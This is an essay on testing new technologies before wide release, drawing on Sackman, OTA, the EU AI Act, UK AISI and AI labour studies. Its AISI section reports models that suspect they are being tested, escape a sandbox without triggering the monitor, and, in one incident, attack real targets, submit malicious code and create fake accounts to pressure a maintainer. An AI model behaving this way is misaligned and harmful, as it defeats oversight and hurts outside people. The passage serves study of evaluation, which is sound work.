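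Prechelt also objected to comparing the best person with the worst, because the ratio tends to grow as researchers test more people. He preferred to compare the median times of the faster and slower halves of a group. In data on 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, the slower half typically took about twice as long. Sackman's famous ratio of 28 to 1 was therefore misleading, but his basic observation was right, because the difference between the halves was still larger than the typical difference between two experimental conditions.

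If residents in a trial of a community information utility differ in skill more than the services differ in quality, a good average result can hide a group that gets nothing from a service. The town would need to test far more than twelve people and publish separate results for beginners, older residents and others who might struggle.

### A later trial with AI coding tools

Almost sixty years after Grant and Sackman's experiment, the research organisation METR ran a similar trial of AI programming tools. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Because the programmers defined the tasks before learning whether they could use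 AI, they could not make it look productive by splitting one job into several.

The researchers defined the effect as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. They found an increase of 19 percent, so work that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent.

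Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how people spent their time. Sackman had complained in 1968 that nobody had done this kind of time-and-motion study of people solving problems with computers.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and among people who already knew their projects very well. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten returning programmers had taken 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones 4 percent less. Both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in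 pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while waiting for AI agents, programs that carry out a task largely by themselves.

METR's difficulty supports Sackman's view that society should test a service before it spreads. Once people depend on a tool, those who value it most will not join a trial where they might have to do without it.

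METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they created with AI. Such a survey can capture benefits that timing tasks would miss, such as an interactive display that would have taken a researcher too long to be worth making without AI. But the answers are people's own estimates, and the first trial had shown that such estimates can be far from measured times.

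Company records can also show effects on people other than the programmer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that the firm Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A trial that timed only the person writing the code would miss some of this extra work. But these records have no randomly chosen control group, so other changes at the companies may explain part of the increase.

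### Six supposedly easy systems

Programmers are a poor guide to how the general public will respond to a computer. Sackman's *Some Exploratory Experience with Easy Computer Systems* (1973) reviewed six systems that were supposed to be easy to use, ranging from interactive graphics to simple information retrieval. Their users included executives, scientists, students and residents of poor urban neighbourhoods. He traced the failures to causes including culture shock and overselling. Some systems succeeded because they gave people faster and better solutions at work, others because active supporters promoted them in the community. He found no simple rule that separated success from failure.

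An experiment with professional programmers would not reveal problems like culture shock. But Sackman had only six cases, and he could not separate the effect of a system from the effect of its promoters. If people in one town used a terminal because enthusiastic neighbours persuaded them to, hardly anyone might use the same terminal in another town. This fits Churchman's doubt that easier access to information would change much by itself. A trial of an information utility would have to record who promoted it and how, as well as how the equipment performed.

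Sackman and Blackwell (1974), in *Studies in Real-World Problem Solving with and without Computers*, tried to study everyday work with more measurement. They asked 43 people to each report two problems from their jobs, one solved with a computer and one without, on a questionnaire with about 400 rating items. Comparing two problems from the same person removes some differences in ability. But the problems may have differed in many ways besides the use of a computer, and the researchers relied on people's own accounts.

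### Forecasts from expert panels

Many organisations used Delphi to forecast what a technology would do to society in twenty years, which none of these methods can do. Researchers at RAND had begun to develop Delphi in the late 1940s. The organiser sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer anonymously. It might ask when a certain invention will come into use. The organiser then shows the experts the group's median and the spread of its answers, may ask those with extreme views to explain them, and lets everyone answer again. After several rounds, the median of the last answers usually becomes the forecast.

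Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, argued that this method worked better than a meeting, where people tend to conform and the person who talks most has too much influence. The median is also always at least as close to the true answer as half the group is. If the true answer is above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and the reverse holds if the true answer is below it. To test the value of repeated rounds, Dalkey asked students about 350 almanac questions whose answers the researchers knew. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not, whereas face-to-face discussion more often made them worse.

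In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. He had examined about 150 studies and compared the method with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He thought many questions were so vague that experts could name the same year while imagining different events. He also found no study that listed the training and experience qualifying each panellist as an expert.

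His most alarming example came from a report in *The New Yorker* about a Delphi panel on safe exposure to asbestos. According to the report, only one of the panel's health experts, Dr. Selikoff, had no financial ties to the industry. He asked why anyone needed to guess about the biological effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

Sackman also doubted that expertise improved forecasts of complex social events. In a Bell Canada study of future home communications, Bedford found remarkably few differences between the answers of 25 housewives and 26 experts. But similar answers do not prove that both groups are equally accurate. Sackman was also too quick to dismiss evidence for expertise. In Campbell's experiment on economic forecasting, the more experienced group did better in 20 comparisons, worse in 10 and equally well in 2. Sackman treated this result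 as marginal because it reached only the 10 percent level of significance, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Sackman criticised Delphi consensus more strongly. Once panellists have seen the group's median, their next answers are no longer independent, so growing agreement may only mean that they have moved towards it. Dropouts can add to this false agreement. Bedford found that those who left his study were considerably more critical of it than those who stayed.

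Researchers also rarely checked the forecasts against what happened. Sackman complained that when Martino compared earlier predictions with outcomes, he used pooled opinion to decide the outcomes as well. Sackman also objected to Martino's claim that two panels had been highly consistent. Their median dates typically differed by 3.5 years, which Sackman converted into a margin of about seven years either way, a wide margin for events expected within twenty years.

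Sackman acknowledged that he had not surveyed all applications of Delphi, and that the unreliability of most results was "suggested, but not proven". He still recommended abandoning the method, on the grounds that its users had to prove it worked. Supporters replied that Delphi was a tool, and that nobody runs a new experiment each time they use a ruler. Sackman answered that a questionnaire is reliable only under the conditions in which researchers have validated it. Supporters also pointed to Dalkey's almanac results, but Sackman thought estimates of existing facts revealed little about forecasts of complex events.

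Sackman was right about this limit, but Dalkey had at least made the comparison Sackman wanted, between group estimates and the truth. A planner who gives up Delphi still needs a forecast and may get it from a committee, which did worse in Dalkey's experiments. Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting techniques. His preferred alternative, a professionally designed questionnaire, could have clearer questions and a better sample, but nobody could check its twenty-year forecasts any sooner than Delphi's.

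Forecasts about AI raise the same problem. Becker and colleagues asked experts to predict one clearly defined number, the result of their trial, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39 percent and the machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent, but the trial soon showed that both groups were wrong. Survey forecasts of when AI will match human professionals cannot be scored so quickly, and people may disagree about whether the event has happened.

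By Sackman's standards, the organisers of such a survey should define the milestone precisely, explain how they chose the experts, and publish the full range of first answers and how many people declined to take part. They could also ask the same experts about events due within a year and score those predictions. Good scores would give some reason to trust the panel, but someone who predicts next year well may still be wrong about the next twenty years. Sackman saw the same weakness in the almanac questions.

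## Technology assessment and AI governance compared with Sackman's plan

Several public bodies have done part of what Sackman asked for, and their records give some idea of whether his plan could work. They can be compared by whether anyone planned before the technology came into use, whether anyone tested it and measured the results, and whether the public had power over the outcome. Similar ideas do not prove that Sackman influenced these bodies, because planning and social experiments had many supporters in the 1960s.

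### The 1966 commission on automation

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. The New York Review of Books described its task as "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's fourteen members included company heads, union leaders, academics and the director of a civil rights organisation. They published their findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

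The commission found that output per hour had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 percent a year. If working hours stayed the same, output would therefore have to grow by about 5.2 percent a year (1.032 × 1.019 ≈ 1.052) to keep unemployment from rising. The commission blamed the previous decade's high unemployment on economic growth that was too slow. It thought technology helped determine who lost their jobs, but the growth of demand determined how many people were out of work.

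The commission also wanted the government to explore a system of "social accounts". Ordinary national accounts count a new factory as growth, and if the factory pollutes a stream, they also count the plant built to filter the water. Social accounts would record costs such as pollution and lost jobs, and show who bore them. Federal grants would pay for trials of new ideas in fields such as city planning, and the ideas that worked could become official policy. These trials resemble Sackman's prototypes, but the commission reported a year before he published his 1967 book, so the similarity is a parallel rather than a sign of his influence.

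The commission's members disagreed about who should set the country's goals. The commission favoured a permanent body of private citizens that would monitor social change and point out the alternatives. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, objected that an official body would let "a select elite" set the goals. Three union leaders and two other members wanted to go further and have voluntary national economic planning that involved representatives of the main interest groups. Sackman also feared a technological elite, but Sporn's objection applies to whoever would run Sackman's trials too.

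Thomas Watson of IBM joined the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation about computers because his company made computers. This dealt with his conflict of interest, but the member who knew the computer business best therefore did not endorse the advice on computers.

The commission looked ten years ahead, although American manufacturers were already using thousands of computers. It proposed trials but did not run any, and its recommendations were not binding.

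### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its staff defined a question, gathered expert opinion, often through outside contractors, and had the analysis reviewed. A board from both parties and both houses of Congress oversaw the work. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* adds that congressional committees requested all the projects, and that OTA released its reports to Congress and the public at the same time.

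Some of this work was close to Sackman's subject. *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (O'Neill, 1971) assessed computer networks for the White House science office. OTA later studied national information systems for the House and Senate judiciary committees and a third committee, with separate reports on computerised criminal records, electronic mail and electronic funds transfer. OTA analysed such systems for legislators, whereas Sackman wanted a community to try one and vote on what to change.

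A full OTA assessment typically took eighteen months to two years, and Congress had sometimes made its decision by then. OTA also struggled to convince everybody that it was neutral. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias in its paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the programme's own office questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it, and they told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Sackman's question about who evaluates the evaluators was hard to answer here, because each side could accuse the other's experts of having an interest in the result.

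Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a wider effort to cut government spending. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said other agencies did the same work. Supporters proposed cutting OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, but it closed anyway. The argument about duplication looks weak in hindsight, since Congress began asking its audit office for technology assessments a few years later. That office produced only 16 between 2002 and 2019.

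The public had little direct part in OTA's work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* criticises OTA for never developing a way to use the informed views of ordinary people. Former staff disputed this, and one called public participation a bedrock principle, but he was referring to organised groups. Farmers, for example, could be represented on a panel by their association, with no obvious way for a farmer who disagreed with it to take part.

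OTA often looked ahead, but it studied technologies without testing them in public trials, and voters could influence it only through their representatives. The Congressional Research Service traces the proposal for the office to a bill by Representative Emilio Daddario. Without evidence that Daddario drew on Sackman, OTA's similarity to Sackman's plan does not show influence either.

### Too early to know, too late to change

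A faster OTA would still have faced a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Cars are a good example. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* points out that the danger of being hit by a car can put people off cycling, even if they never drive. A town that tried out twenty cars would probably not have noticed this effect, because the roads would still have been quiet. Once most families had cars, the effect would have been easy to measure, but by then people would have bought houses they could reach only by driving.

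Sackman's prototypes would reveal little about effects that depend on nearly everyone using a technology. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct after they turn out to be wrong. Sackman's rule that the public should take part while a system is still easy to change has the same purpose, but Collingridge's advice also covers mistakes that nobody finds in time.

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed that social scientists work with scientists and engineers from the start, instead of assessing a finished product. They suggested four kinds of work: studying how society dealt with similar technologies in the past; mapping current research; following public attitudes and giving early warning of problems; and assessing the options with the people affected. Suppose a laboratory is developing a sensor that can recognise people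 in the street. A social scientist there could interview residents while the engineers were still deciding whether the sensor should store faces and could leave that feature out with almost no extra work.

This approach replaces one big forecast with many small corrections, so it is a reasonable answer to Collingridge. It also depends on someone having the authority to act on what the social scientist learns. If the laboratory's sponsor wants the faces stored, an early warning may change nothing. Sackman would have recognised the approach, but this is another parallel, because "real-time" was already a common term in computing and the shared term is not evidence that the approach drew on his work.

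### The European Union's powers and its sandboxes

The European Union can do more than advise. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, and restrict their access to the market. Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to fine the models' providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

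The Commission can therefore act when a model does badly in an evaluation, a power OTA never had. But the Act largely exempts companies' research and testing before they put a model on the market. Europeans influence enforcement through their governments and the European Parliament, and have no direct say over a particular model.

The Act's regulatory sandboxes come closer to Sackman's prototypes. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product under a regulator's supervision before or during its release. As adopted in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox operating by 2 August 2026. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, which can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the authority reports on what happened and what it learned.

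Sackman wanted those in charge to publish the results so that people could debate them. Under the Act, the public sees the final report only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose trial went badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports may give too favourable a picture. Companies also choose which products to bring, and nobody asks a town's residents whether they want them.

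### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has concentrated on testing. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government set up the institute in 2023, and its researchers studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in the following two years. They test many models before release and publish measured results. In one case, the time experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The researchers still found some way around the protections of every system they tested.

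The AI Security Institute is the closest match to Sackman's demand for continual, independent testing, but it gives officials the facts and leaves the decisions to others. The government wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's trends report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

#### When a model suspects a test

Sackman assumed that a system would behave in a trial much as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is now doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people supervise AI systems are weakening. One difficulty is that a model may suspect it is being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being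 evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one test.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still act as usual. But the effect could be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of trial runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 percent of them (0.04 × 10). If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of tasks after release, it will misbehave in 9 percent of them (0.9 × 10), more than twenty times as often as in the trial. These rates are invented, but they show why testers need to know how suspicion changes a model's behaviour.

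In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the website LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had provided little of this information. The company examined the model's internal workings and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. It did not estimate how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. Testers could measure this effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without the clues that suggest a test, though this gets harder as models notice subtler clues.

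AISI also measured how often models could leave a sandbox, a computer environment that restricts what a program can do. 凤凰网 reports that 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the most weakly protected simulation succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, which that figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitoring program checked its actions without reading its reasoning. The test is therefore a good way to find out whether the monitor can miss an escape, though it gives a poor estimate of how often the model would escape in ordinary use.

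#### Harm from the test itself

A test can also affect people outside it. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this had caused no real-world harm.

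In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is less reassuring, because it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

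AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed tests before resuming most of the paused tests about two months later. Sackman wanted this kind of correction, with a published account of the failure and a pause while people fixed it. The incident also shows that testing before release does not always keep the public out of danger.

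### Asking the public how AI should behave

None of these bodies gives ordinary people as large a part as Sackman wanted. Some AI companies have asked the public for its views. In 2025 OpenAI described one such exercise in *Collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked a model's possible answers to requests on which reasonable people might disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and used the disagreements to draft changes to it.

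The exercise led OpenAI to adopt some changes, but the company rejected or postponed others, and participants could not overrule it. OpenAI also chose the questions. Participants could say which answer they preferred, but they could not decide whether the company should release a model.

The main weakness was the public's limited power, not the number of participants, since a random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion on a yes-or-no question to within about three percentage points. To give the public the power Sackman had in mind, OpenAI would have had to let people propose questions and commit itself in advance to following the answers, at least on some subjects. A company has reasons to refuse, since the law may hold it responsible for harm from the public's choice. An elected government could make the commitment more easily, but it would know less about the model.

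### Missing jobs and the missing comparison group

The debate about AI and jobs shows what people lose when nobody plans the measurements in advance. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organisations that study work. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies are hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff.

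AI may be the cause, but the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. If the trend and the actual figures started from the same point in 2019, a trend with yearly growth about two-thirds of a percentage point lower would have removed the whole gap by 2026. The pre-pandemic trend is only a guess at how many jobs there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

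A comparison group gives a better guess. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations that use AI heavily with others, before and after 2023. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed one. If, hypothetically, hiring fell by 10 percent in exposed occupations and by 4 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 6 percentage points. Across 321 occupations, they found that real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent in the exposed ones, with no detectable effect on employment.

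*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Both studies can be right, since a fall in hiring affects newcomers first and may hardly change the total number of people in an occupation. But neither group of researchers decided who would be exposed to AI. If higher interest rates hurt software companies more than hospitals, for example, part of the difference between programmers and nurses is not due to AI.

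A planned, randomized trial would have dealt with this. Before a general release, a government could have recruited several hundred employers and given a randomly chosen half of them the AI tools a year before the rest. It would have recorded hiring, wages and the number of entry-level jobs at every employer for a year beforehand, and announced which of these figures it would use to judge the result. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom would have affected both halves about equally, so a lasting difference between them would have been good evidence of the tools' effect.

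#### Whether a society can run the experiment

The obvious objection is that a society-wide release can't be a controlled experiment, because there is no second society to compare it with. It is also hard to keep AI services from a comparison group, since employees can use them on their phones. Employers with the tools may take customers from those without them, and the resulting job losses in the comparison group would make the tools look better than they are. Some effects appear only when everyone has the technology. For example, students may choose different degrees if they believe AI will do the work of a junior accountant, but a one-year trial is unlikely to change their choices.

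These are good reasons to expect less from a trial, but they do not rule one out. In 1968 the US government began an experiment in New Jersey that gave randomly chosen poor families a guaranteed income and compared them with similar families. It could show how the payments affected work in the families that received them, but not what would happen if every poor family in the country did. An AI trial could use whole regions instead of single employers to capture more of the competition between companies. It would need many regions, however, and would still miss effects that spread across the country or abroad. The comparison group would also go without any benefits for a year.

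#### Consent

Consent is harder to arrange than a comparison group. A patient can usually refuse to take part in a medical trial, but a clerk whose employer joins an AI trial may have to choose between taking part and resigning. A young person who would have been hired as the next clerk does not know there was a trial. If the organisers include only people who agree, they get the problem METR had when the programmers who valued AI most stayed away.

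Sackman's solution was collective, so a town could approve a trial by a vote. Democracies settle most things that affect everyone this way, including taxes and roads, but a majority can also vote to test something risky on a minority. If most of a town's residents are retired, they might approve a trial whose costs fall almost entirely on its office workers. The vote would be fairer if the affected workers had to agree separately, or if the town promised beforehand to make up lost wages.

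When a technology is released without a trial, nobody asks the clerks for their consent either, and without a comparison group they may never find out whether they lost their jobs because of AI. That is a strong reason to prefer a planned trial to an unplanned release. It does not entitle the organisers to impose any trial they like, since a person can object to both, and the software maintainer in AISI's test had agreed to neither.
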